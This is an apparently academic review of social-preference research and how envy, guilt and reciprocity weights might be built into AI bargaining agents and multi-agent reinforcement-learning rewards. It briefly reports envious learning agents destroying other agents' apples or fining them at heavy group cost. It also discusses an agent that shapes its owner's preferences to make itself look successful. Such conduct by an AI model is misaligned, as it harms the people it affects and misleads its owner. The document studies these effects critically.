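In List's 2006 study of sports-card dealers, dealers who knew they were in an experiment supplied better cards to buyers who offered more. At a card show where dealers did not know they were being studied, those from out of town gave little extra quality for the higher price, while local dealers, who had a reputation to protect, gave more. In another 2006 study, Uri Gneezy and List hired students to enter library data for $12 an hour, then surprised some of them by raising their hourly pay to $20. The better-paid students worked harder for about the first 90 minutes, after which the difference disappeared.

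For *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013), Winking and Mizer ran an experiment at bus stops in Las Vegas. A man who said he was leaving town gave people casino chips that they could share with a stranger nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any, whereas people who knew about it gave about as much as participants do in laboratory dictator games. But the bus stop differs from the laboratory in several ways. For example, sharing with a stranger may not have occurred to people until a researcher mentioned it.

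Other findings suggest that scrutiny matters less than Levitt and List believe. In *Big experimenter is watching you!*, Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012) hid participants' choices from the experimenter in dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and found only small effects that could be due to chance. However, participants still knew they were in a study. In a reply to Levitt and List, Colin Camerer questioned how firmly the card-dealer data support their conclusion. He argued that laboratory and field results usually agree when the laboratory task closely matches the situation outside.

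People can also be kind when no researcher seems to be present. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at reception desks in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing about $13, although a selfish employee would have had more reason to keep the wallets with money.

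The evidence doesn't support lowering laboratory estimates by a fixed amount to describe life outside the laboratory. The behaviour of the card dealers and the people at the bus stop suggests that laboratory estimates of β may be too high for anonymous dealings, but honesty about a lost wallet and generosity with a windfall may follow different norms.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

In *Reciprocity: Weak or strong?* (2012), Francesco Guala accepts that people in experiments will pay to punish free riders, but he doubts that such costly punishment sustains cooperation elsewhere. The anthropological records he reviewed contain little sign of individuals punishing others at great loss to themselves. Small societies tend to use gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which demand little of each person, or they act together and share the burden. Larger societies have courts and police.

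The Hadza fit this account. According to Henrich and colleagues, many Hadza hunters share meat because they fear gossip and ostracism, and the players seem to have expected punishment in the ultimatum game too. The responder's only available sanction in the game was to reject the offer, which cost him his own share. A rejection may therefore show that someone wants to respond to unfairness, without showing that he would still give up his share if he could respond at a smaller loss to himself.

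In *Norm enforcement in the city* (2012), Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had actors drop litter or block other passengers on escalators in the Athens metro to see whether bystanders would punish them. Most bystanders did nothing. Their inaction is hard to interpret, because they might have feared a fight or not cared about the norm. But it supports Guala's warning against assuming that people behave outside the laboratory as they do in a punishment game.

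If Guala is right, a designer should be especially careful with parameters that make an agent pay to punish, such as a high α estimated from rejected offers. In most real markets, an agent that receives a poor offer has cheaper responses, such as making a counter-offer, leaving a bad review or finding another buyer. The designer can't tell which of these the agent's owner would prefer from a weight estimated in a game that doesn't include them.

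### Comparing the same people in games and in life

People could give less on average outside the laboratory while the same people remained the most generous. To test this, researchers need to observe each person in both settings. Benz and Meier (2008), in *Do people behave in experiments as in the field?*, compared the Zurich students' donations to the two university funds with their giving in a dictator game in which the recipients were the same two funds. The correlations between giving in the game and giving on the enrolment form were about 0.25 to 0.40.

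The students were more generous in the experiment than outside it. Levitt and List point out that even those who had never given to the funds donated about 60% of their experimental money. A laboratory choice can therefore help identify who is likely to give more, while greatly overstating how much people give. The experiment also matched the outside setting unusually closely, since the recipients were the same in both.

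Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, found a weaker relationship when the tasks were less alike. The same participants played several standard games, had opportunities to help or donate outside them, and reported how they had behaved in the past. Their choices in the games were poor predictors of both their behaviour outside the games and their reported past behaviour. In the earlier studies the paper reviewed, the average correlation between games and field behaviour was about 0.14, and most of the relationships were not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation between people, compared with 16% for a correlation of 0.40.

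Part of the problem may be that one game and one good deed are both noisy measures of a person's character. Someone who usually helps may be late for a train on the day a researcher drops a box in front of her. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of game × reliability of field measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between behaviour in a game and good deeds outside the laboratory is 0.5. If reliability is 0.5 for the game and 0.2 for a single good deed, the observed correlation will be only 0.16.

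Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested this idea in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023). Participants recorded their helpful acts over 14 days and played three games on seven occasions. A single game predicted a single act poorly, as before, but predictions improved greatly when the researchers combined more games and more acts. Games therefore seem to measure a lasting tendency, though participants reported their own good deeds and may have exaggerated them. The Global Preferences Survey has the same weakness. The social preferences it measures predict donating, volunteering and helping strangers in almost every country, but people described both their preferences and their behaviour in the same interviews.

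Some studies compare choices in experiments with observed behaviour instead of self-reports. Dean Karlan (2005) had members of a Peruvian lending programme play the trust game and then checked their loans. People who returned more money as second players were more likely to repay their loans a year later. People who handed over more as first players were more likely to have trouble repaying, which suggests that their choices reflected a taste for risk as well as trust. A designer who wants to predict reliability should therefore use second players' choices.

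### What a parameter from one setting supports in another

A designer can use laboratory weights to choose which motives an agent should be able to express and to make a first guess at how strong each should be. The guess is better when the new situation resembles the game in what people give up, who receives it and who will find out. A β estimated from trust games among Dutch students may be a reasonable starting point for an app that lets Dutch students split shared costs, but it is a poor one for an agent acting for a landlord in Lima.

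The agent can use the correlations to decide how far to rely on an individual customer's choices in a game. The best simple way to forecast how far she is from the average outside the game is to multiply her distance from the average in the game by the correlation, with both distances in standard deviations. If she is one standard deviation more generous than average in the game and the correlation is 0.14, the agent should expect her to be 0.14 standard deviations more generous than average in a real deal. Even with a correlation of 0.40, it should expect her to be closer to the average than to her own score. The agent also needs to know the average for that kind of deal, which it can't learn from the game.

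Country averages are more useful for predicting the behaviour of many people in a market than for representing one person. An agent that makes thousands of offers in a country can gain from a small difference in the average response, and it will correct a wrong expectation as replies come in. Replies will not correct a wrong β in the agent's objective, because the agent uses that same β to score its deals and so counts each one as a success. A firm entering a new market would do better to have a few hundred local customers set the terms of real deals, and to re-estimate the weights from their choices.

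## Deciding which preferences an AI should have

Every formula for social preferences starts with the player's own payoff. An AI agent that sells a bike keeps none of the money, so a designer has to replace the player's own payoff with someone else's before the measured weights mean anything.

### Whose payoff is the agent's own?

The obvious choice is to give an AI the preferences of its **principal**, the person or organisation it acts for. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical paper in welfare economics, takes this approach. It has no separate account for an AI delegate. The resources the delegate uses count as a cost to the principal, as does any loss from its pursuing something other than the principal's welfare. If one agent hires another, the costs are still assigned to the person they ultimately act for.

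The principal isn't always the person the agent talks to. A shop's AI sales assistant works for the shop, but its user is the customer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) leaves open whether developers should consider only the user or other people too. According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), some agents may represent groups or organisations, while others may act independently and pursue goals that society broadly shares.

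The choice of whose gain counts as "own" can matter more than the weights. Suppose the agent in the bike sale has a guilt weight β of 0.3. If "own" means the seller's gain, the agent pushes the price up to $70, the most the buyer would pay. If "own" means the buyer's gain, it pushes the price down to $30, the least the seller would take. The agent stops at $50 in both cases only if β is above 0.5.

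| "Own" payoff | What guilt does | What envy does |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's | Gives up the principal's money when the principal gains more | Refuses some profitable deals because the other side gains more |
| The user's (a shop's customer) | Moves money to the shop when the customer gains more | Steers the customer away from some good deals because the shop gains more |
| Nobody's | Merges with envy into one dislike of the gap | Merges with guilt |

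Envy and guilt describe what a person is willing to pay for. An AI agent given these preferences spends its owner's money on them, though the owner may feel neither. A player who rejects $20 out of $100 because of envy loses the money but avoids a result he dislikes. If an agent rejects the same offer on behalf of an owner who would have been glad of the $20, the owner loses the money and gets nothing in return.

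The last row of the table applies to an agent that divides a bonus between two colleagues. It has no lead to feel guilty about and no shortfall to envy. In Charness and Rabin's formula, the weight on its own payoff is zero, which leaves

utility = σ × total of both payoffs + (1 − 2σ) × the lower payoff

The agent considers only the total payoff when σ is 0.5, and only the lower payoff when σ is zero. A designer can't use the Tilburg estimates to choose between these values or any others, because every participant was one of the two players.

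People who bargain with an AI agent may give little weight to the human it represents. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although people made all the decisions. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled human, mostly because they got smaller shares of the deals they joined. The gap was £0.148 per round when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, and £0.160 when they described it as independent. This difference could easily be due to chance, though the experiment can't rule out a small benefit from mentioning a human. An owner who gives an agent her own social preferences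 may therefore still earn less than she would by bargaining in person.

### What people do and what they approve of

In laboratory dictator games, people give away 28% of the money on average, and more than a third give nothing. They may want an agent to divide money for them in the same way, or they may expect better of it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, using Krupka and Weber's method of rewarding participants who guess the most common rating of an action.

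In the first experiment, a representative sample of 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated 11 ways of splitting £10 in the dictator game, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). For half of the participants, the dictator was a person, and for the other half, a person had left the decision to a language model. Both groups gave the even split the highest rating. But participants rated every gift from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when it came from a model, and the difference was largest at £4 (0.21) and £5 (0.20).

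Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that low offers from a model shift people's expectations towards more equal offers. But the rating of the even split fell almost as much as the rating of a £4 gift, probably partly because people dislike leaving the decision to a model at all, which raising β would not change.

The second experiment asked a representative sample of 1,505 people in the United States to rate how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. Participants saw two people playing, a model proposing for a person, or a model responding for a person. They rated rejection as no less appropriate when a model rejected the offer than when a person did. They also didn't rate rejecting a low offer as more appropriate when a model had made it. But they did rate rejecting an offer of more than half as more appropriate, by 0.12 to 0.17, when it came from a model. Niszczota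 and Antoniou suggest that people object to a model giving away too much of its owner's money, though rejecting the offer wouldn't help the owner, who would then lose her share as well.

These ratings show what people believe others approve of, which may differ from what they would do. In a repeated ultimatum game that Borthakur and colleagues ran in 2025, people rejected low offers more often from an AI than from a person, and generous offers less often. Still, the dictator game ratings differ enough from ordinary behaviour to affect how an agent should be designed. An agent with the average Tilburg β of 0.24 would give nothing in that game, and would need a β above 0.5 to make the even split that both British groups rated highest.

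Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that data can't settle whether to build in the preferences people show in their behaviour or the norms they report. People could be mistaken, so the fact that they do something doesn't mean they ought to do it. The same applies to what they believe, so norm ratings can't settle the question either. He also lists three problems with preferences inferred from behaviour: people choose things that harm them, some want to control or hurt others, and people with few opportunities learn to want less.

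The last problem is easy to miss in bargaining. A tenant who has only had bad landlords may accept any terms a landlord offers. A researcher would estimate her envy weight as close to zero, and an agent bargaining for her with that weight would keep accepting bad terms.

Choices with money at stake at least show which trade-offs people accept. People in the British study rated the even split highest, but their ratings don't show what anyone would pay for it. The Tilburg trust games do show a trade-off, since fewer people returned money when it cost them more. A designer who ignored such evidence might build an agent that few owners would use. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take a sensible middle position, treating the preferences people express as information about what they care about, and not as the goal itself.

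Some behaviour that looks like a mistake may be useful. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation with AI help, cites evidence that human traders follow fairness norms that lower the total gain. It adds that following these norms may sustain cooperation and show others that a trader can be trusted. An agent that maximised total gain would lose those benefits.

People may also behave differently when they act through an agent. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed, and other work in which delegation led to selfishness and cheating. The β that a person shows in a game may therefore differ from the one she would choose for her agent. Researchers could measure the chosen β directly by having people set up agents that play for real money.

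The agent may also change what its owner wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with an AI system, so the system can satisfy those preferences by shaping them. Suppose an agent reports after each sale that its owner could have got another $20. She may soon tell it to bargain harder, and a designer who measured only her satisfaction would count the agent as a success if she liked the results.

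### Envy, revenge and favouritism

Few designers would want to copy spite, but envy can make an agent's owner money in bargaining. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder in the ultimatum game with envy weight α rejects any share of the sum below α ÷ (1 + 2α). At the average α in Nunnari and Pozzi's collection, 0.467, the limit is about 24%. A selfish proposer who knows the limit has to offer about $24 out of $100 instead of a token amount, so the owner of an envious agent gains. If the proposer doesn't know the limit and offers $20, the agent refuses and the owner misses out on the $20.

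A fixed minimum would protect the owner as well as envy does. If an agent has publicly committed to refusing less than 24% of the total, a selfish proposer has to offer that much. Unlike an envious agent, this one would have no reason to reject the contract that pays its owner $40 and the other side $75, since $40 is 35% of the total. A minimum is also easier to explain, so there is little reason to build in envy. An owner who would give up $20 to stop a rival from getting $80 can say so, and the designer then has to decide whether to let the agent act on that preference.

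Revenge can also be useful if it deters people from cheating. Niszczota and Antoniou's American participants found it acceptable for a model to reject offers on its owner's behalf. But rejecting an offer ends only one deal, whereas revenge can continue and can punish the wrong people, as it did when students in some cities punished generous players. Automation could make this worse. If two suppliers' agents each respond to a cancelled order by cancelling one themselves, a single mistake can lead them to keep cancelling orders indefinitely.

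Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant might talk an angry user out of harming someone and might refuse to harm others directly. An agent can follow this advice and still protect its owner by refusing to deal again with someone who has cheated. It doesn't need a preference weight that makes it give up some of its own payoff to hurt the cheater.

Favouritism is harder to judge, because an agent is supposed to favour its owner, but not necessarily everyone in the owner's group. Godazgar and colleagues show how a designer could copy group favouritism by accident. When players labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, their opening offers gave 3.33 of the 12 points to the human and 2.39 to the AI. An agent trained on those offers would learn to give other people's agents about a point less than it gives people. If every company trained its agents this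 way, owners would all get worse opening offers from one another's agents, though none of them had asked for it.

The low offers may not reflect a preference, since players may have believed that an AI would accept less. Some partiality is reasonable. An owner may want to sell the bike cheaply to her niece, for example, but she can tell the agent so without giving it a general preference for relatives, compatriots or humans.

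### Combining people who differ

Suppose half the people in a country have a β of zero and half have a β of 0.6. In a trust game where returning money takes a β of 0.25, half of them return it. The same half return it in a game where the threshold is 0.375. A designer who wants one agent to stand for all of them could try any of these methods:

| Method | Returns money at 0.25 | Returns money at 0.375 |
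|---|---|---|
| Give the agent the mean β of 0.3 | always | never |
| Draw one person's β at random for each deal | half the time | half the time |
| Majority vote, with one extra person at 0.6 | always | always |
| Majority vote, with one extra person at 0 | never | never |
| A standard for the role: "return money held in trust" | always | always |

The mean matches nobody's conduct, but it has a well-known theorem behind it. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a ranking of outcomes for a whole society must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how AI researchers later applied this to an AI system that serves many people. For the theorem to hold there, the AI and all the people must maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the AI must prefer one outcome to another whenever everyone does. With equal weights,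 the sum for the two halves of the country is

½ × (own payoff − 0 × lead) + ½ × (own payoff − 0.6 × lead) = own payoff − 0.3 × lead

So the theorem leads to the mean β only if a point of utility counts the same for everyone. People's choices can't show whether it does. If the utility of the guilt-prone half counts double, the combined β is 0.4, and the agent returns the money in both games.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the theorem most naturally covers preferences about a person's own welfare. With social preferences, the sum of utilities counts some people's payoffs more than once. Suppose Ann gives Bob's payoff a weight of 0.4 and her own a weight of 1, while Bob cares only about his own payoff. Their utilities add up to Ann's payoff plus 1.4 times Bob's. An AI that maximised this sum would take a dollar from Ann whenever Bob got more than 71 cents of it, so Ann would lose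 money because she cares about Bob and he doesn't care about her.

Drawing a type at random preserves the differences between people, which makes it a good way to simulate a market. It is less suitable for dealing with customers, because two people who behaved identically could get different terms purely by chance. An agent with a single owner can ask her what she wants instead of drawing a type at random.

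Voting is familiar and easy to explain. If people vote on one weight, and everyone prefers values closer to their own, the median value wins. In the divided country, however, one extra person on either side decides the result. Voting on several weights at once creates further problems. Gabriel cites results, going back to Kenneth Arrow, showing that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates at least one mild condition of reasonableness.

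Many developers train language models on people's judgements of the models' outputs, and may also be holding a vote without realising it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that pooling many people's judgements this way amounts to a **Borda count**, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. They object to treating all the judgements equally when a few people bear most of the harm, and suggest giving those people more weight or, in some cases, a veto.

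They mainly propose that an AI system follow standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of using preferences as the target. A seller's agent could then favour its owner but not lie, while a mediator would have to give both sides equal weight. People with a β of zero and people with a β of 0.6 might agree that an agent must return deposits, since any of them could be the depositor.

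But a standard such as "deal fairly" doesn't determine a price. Gabriel notes that people can agree on words like "fairness" and still disagree about what they require. Someone therefore has to choose a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people know how to trade one value against another. Selling a bike seems to be a task of this kind, so their argument is compatible with using a β, as long as the standards for the role come first.

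### Letting people choose the rule

Two teams led from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked people directly to choose between rules. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. One player received 10 coins per round, and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. The players put coins into a shared fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then determined how much each player got back.

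The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then had an AI search for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Next, 2,508 new participants played under the AI's rule and one of three alternative rules, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
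|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By how many coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By what fraction of their coins each player put in | 54.5% |

The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid back almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. Voters seem to have liked a penalty for free riders that applied to everyone. When the starting amounts were most unequal, the AI's rule won 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is too close to show which one voters preferred.

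Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When the starting amounts were unequal, the rule paid mostly the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richest player stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. Overall, 57.2% of another 736 participants preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. Data on how people behave can therefore be useful even when a vote decides what the AI should do, because they help predict how people will respond to each rule.

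The votes are less useful as evidence of what people think is fair, because the players knew whether they were rich or poor and voted on a rule that would affect their pay. When the starting amounts were unequal, three of the four voters in each group had also started with less.

The **veil of ignorance** is meant to remove this self-interest. In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, people choose principles for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Gabriel proposed using it to choose principles for AI. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five online studies, recruiting 2,508 people and analysing the choices of 2,101.

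Each participant harvested trees in a group of four whose fields varied in quality, and chose whether an AI assistant would help those with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. Some participants chose before learning which field they had. In four of the five studies, they were more likely than those who knew their field to have the assistant help the worst-off. Their odds of choosing this were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest studies. The fifth study, which called the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no reliable difference.

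The researchers then assigned participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, of 890 UK residents, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have gained by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had not. However, the second choice was hypothetical, so they lost nothing by keeping to their first.

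Weidinger and colleagues believe the veil works by making people think about fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But participants explained their choices afterwards, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason. People behind the veil also favoured the worst-off when they knew the other players were computer programs, which is hard to explain as concern for others.

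A designer can't infer a weight from these choices. Helping only the worst-off corresponds to a σ of zero in the formula for a neutral agent, and maximising the harvest corresponds to 0.5. Researchers would have to offer intermediate principles to find out where people stand between these values, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing some that combine the two. They also recommend studying assistants that belong to one of the parties, since theirs belonged to nobody.

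In the bike sale, it matters a lot whom the agent works for. Someone who is equally likely to be the buyer or the seller expects to gain $20 at any price from $30 to $70. If she is cautious or dislikes gaps between the two sides' gains, she will choose $50. Once she knows that she is the seller, she can do better with an agent that pushes for $70, and a company that sells agents has a strong incentive to offer her one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the same problem for impartial AI in general, so they look for norms that self-interested parties would all gain by keeping. A rule that agents should aim for the middle price would probably last only if it bound both buyers' and sellers' agents.

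## Building the preference into the reward of a learning agent

A designer who has chosen a formula and its weights can build them in through **reward shaping**, which means adding terms to a task's existing reward to steer what the program learns. For a social preference, the added term depends on the other agents' rewards. The bike seller's agent is an easy case because the only thing to settle is one price. Most learning agents take hundreds of actions, and the agents around them receive rewards at different moments. An agent that compared only current rewards would incur a guilt penalty whenever it received a reward and an envy penalty whenever a neighbour did, even if they all ended with the same total.

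### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, got round this by comparing running totals in which old rewards gradually fade:

smoothed reward = γλ × previous smoothed reward + reward at this step

The product γλ is a number below 1 that the designer sets. They then put the smoothed rewards into Fehr and Schmidt's formula, in its version for several players:

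shaped reward = own reward at this step − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

Anyone who is not ahead of the agent counts as zero in its average shortfall, and anyone who is not behind the agent counts as zero in its average lead.

Suppose γλ is 0.9 and three agents, A, B and C, have smoothed rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A now eats an apple worth 1 and the others get nothing. A's smoothed reward becomes 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8, B's falls to 0.9 and C's stays at 0. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the shaped rewards are:

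| Agent | Average shortfall | Average lead | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.35 | 1 − 0.05 × 2.35 = 0.88 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.45 | −5 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.45 = −4.77 |
| C | 1.85 | 0 | −5 × 1.85 = −9.25 |

Guilt takes about an eighth off A's apple, while envy costs C more than nine apples in a single step.

### Envy and guilt in two apple games

Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind tested the formula on groups of five small neural networks that learned each of two games from scratch. In both games, an apple is worth 1 point of reward, and an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

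Cleanup is a public goods game. Waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples in a separate field, until none grow. Cleaning the river earns no reward, so each agent does best by waiting among the apples while others clean. Harvest is a shared resource game. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. Agents trained only on their own rewards did badly in both games.

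In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group had guilt built into their reward, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned far more. Envy didn't help in that game. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, while envy helped much more. One envious agent out of five was enough, because it fined the others for overharvesting.

Hughes and colleagues explain this in terms of learning. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that cleaning shrinks its lead, since it lets apples grow for the others. In Harvest the agent needs to learn to hold back, but its lead depends too much on where the apples happen to be for it to learn this from guilt. A fine, by contrast, arrives at the moment of overharvesting. When the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared.

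These weights work partly by giving a program an early signal that helps it connect what it does now with a much later loss. If a value of β helps a network learn to clean a river, that is only weak evidence that the value is common among people or that anyone would want it in an agent.

### Weights that nobody measured

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the best, an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Their envy weight is more than ten times the human average in Nunnari and Pozzi's collection (0.467), and their guilt weight is less than a sixth of the human average (0.331).

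Smoothing changes what a weight means, so comparing these weights directly with human ones isn't quite fair. With γλ at 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the smoothed reward now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the step after that, for an eventual total of 10. If an agent stays ahead of everyone, the guilt penalty applies to all 10. At a β of 0.05, the penalty totals 0.5, or half the apple's reward. At the human average it totals more than 3, so the agent would leave free apples on the ground. In a one-off game, that would take a β above 1. To keep the human trade-off, a designer would have to multiply the human weights by 1 − γλ, which gives about 0.05 for envy and 0.03 for guilt. By that measure, the guilt weight in the apple games is close to the human one, and the envy weight is about a hundred times too high. These figures change with γλ.

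The weight that produces cooperation also varies from game to game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures it by having agents exchange a fixed share of their rewards and finding the most that each can keep while the group still learns to cooperate. In *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of such games, agents did well in two versions of Harvest when they exchanged three quarters of their rewards. In a third version, where restraint was harder to learn, they had to exchange all of them, so no single weight measured in people could be the minimum for all three games. A designer who wants cooperation would need to tune the weight to the game. An agent designed to act as people do may sometimes overharvest, because people do too.

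### A guilt weight taken from people

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to replace this tuning with a measurement. They used public data from 40 people who, while in a brain scanner, chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely results. Some choices affected only the participant, and some also affected a partner. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

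Mehta and Shah estimated that a bad result for the partner lowered a participant's happiness by 1.118 points more when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They used this difference as the guilt weight w. They call the weight neurally calibrated, but they calculated it from the happiness ratings alone. Other researchers had earlier linked the same difference to a brain region, the anterior insula.

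They then trained pairs of agents on lotteries modelled on those in the data. An agent that chose the lottery lost w points for every point its partner's result fell below the lottery's average. A typical lottery paid 15 points above or below its average, so the partner fell 15 points short half the time and the expected penalty was 7.5 × w points. The agent should therefore take the lottery only if its average beats the safe payoff by more than 7.5 × w points.

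| Training condition | w | Margin needed | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0.101 |
| Constant chosen by hand | 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.150 |
| Full shortfall | 1 | 7.5 | 0.398 |
| From the happiness ratings | 1.118 | 8.4 | 0.459 |
| People choosing for two | | | 0.484 |

Mehta and Shah's result is too weak to support their conclusion that human data can set the size of a social penalty better than a designer's guess. The standard error of the weight is 7.39, so the data are compatible with weights from about −13 to 16. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They also did only one training run per condition.

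A more basic problem is that the 1.118 is measured in happiness points per bad result, but the agents' reward uses it as payoff points per point of shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of 0.11, and the agents would have behaved almost selfishly.

The match with people also has a simpler explanation. A larger w raises the margin an agent requires, which makes safe choices more common, so some weight was bound to give a result near 0.484. Mehta and Shah tested no weight above 1.118, and a slightly higher one might have come closer. As in the Tilburg estimates, some of the apparent guilt may be caution, because the agents' reward leaves out people's dislike of risk.

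The weight, the lotteries and the target rate all come from the same 40 people doing the same task, so the match is little evidence that the agents would behave like people in any other task. The match is also only on one average, and an agent that ignored the payoffs and picked the safe option at random 48% of the time would match people better than the calibrated agents did. The game is very small, with two agents taking turns over 20 rounds and no choice affecting a later round. Even in this game, guilt made the calibrated pair earn 19% less than the selfish pair.

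### Making others poorer

An envious agent can improve its score by earning more or by making others earn less. In the three-agent example, B scores −4.77 when A eats its apple. If B spends 1 to fine A 50, B's score for that step rises to −2.43, although B has gained nothing and A is now far behind. With the average human weights, B would not fine A, because doing so would lower its score from −0.59 to −8.82, almost entirely through guilt about the large lead the fine creates.

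Hughes and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour. In a two-player game, one agent started with half as many apples as the other and could press a button that destroyed any apples the richer agent had not yet eaten. Envious agents pressed the button, while selfish agents ignored it because pressing it earned them nothing. The envious agents in Harvest saved the apples, but the group lost a very large amount of reward in fines. An owner whose agent enforced good behaviour in this way would bear much of that loss.

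Envy causes a different problem when the agents start from unequal positions. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the man with the conviction serves six years and the other serves one. If the man with the conviction defects while the other cooperates, he serves five years and the other serves three. Defecting saves him one year and narrows the gap between their sentences from five years to two, so an envy term with weight α, which was supposed to encourage cooperation, increases his gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α.

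They correct this by measuring each agent's reward on a scale from its own worst result to its own best. Both prisoners then score 0.67 when both cooperate, which removes the gap. In their unequal versions of the games, agents learned to cooperate faster with this correction. But the corrected formula no longer reflects the five extra years. Applied to rents, it could rate a tenant who gets the best of several bad flats as better off than a landlord who has an average year. That may suit a designer who only wants cooperation, but not one who added the term out of concern for whoever has less.

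### Generous agents among selfish ones

Guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it. A selfish agent can wait among the apples while the guilty ones clean, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". This weakness matters more in a market than in a laboratory group, because a company that sells a bargaining agent can't choose whom the agent meets.

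A reward can make an agent's generosity conditional on how others behave. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes et al., 2019) trains two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" learn only from their own reward. "Imitators" also receive a penalty equal to the square of the difference between their own recent niceness and the innovator's, so they do best when they are about as nice as the innovator. If an innovator becomes greedy, the imitators soon do too, which gives the innovator a selfish reason to be nice.

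The niceness of an action is the imitator's expected future reward after the action minus its expected future reward before it. A network learns to estimate both figures during play. This avoids the beliefs about beliefs that made the economists' reciprocity formulas hard to program. However, the network's estimates already account for the innovator's habits. If an innovator always takes what belongs to the imitator, each theft barely lowers the estimate and so scores close to zero.

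In Cleanup and Harvest, one innovator with four imitators earned much more than five selfish agents. In Cleanup, several imitators would join the innovator when it set off to clean the river. Imitators that copied the innovator's moves but did not match its niceness did no better than selfish agents. The innovator's cooperation did not last without imitators, since cleaning and earnings quickly collapsed when Eccles and colleagues trained several copies of a cooperative innovator together on their own.

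The method did less well in Coins, a two-player game in which a player who takes the other's coin gains 1 point and the other loses 2. The imitators did better than selfish agents but worse than an earlier program that learned one fully cooperative and one fully selfish strategy in advance and switched between them. Eccles and colleagues think the other player can learn more easily from such abrupt responses.

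Their method also requires every agent to have the same actions and payoffs, so it can't be used for a buyer and a seller. For unequal players they suggest **indirect reciprocity**, in which an agent responds to how someone has treated others. Researchers have since taken up the idea. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) cites *Learning fair cooperation in mixed-motive games with indirect reciprocity*.

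### Social value orientation as a target

Psychologists use a measure called **social value orientation**, which scores how much weight a person gives another's payoff relative to their own in a series of allocation choices. They often express it as an angle. At 0° a person cares only about their own payoff, at 45° about both equally, and at 90° only about the other's.

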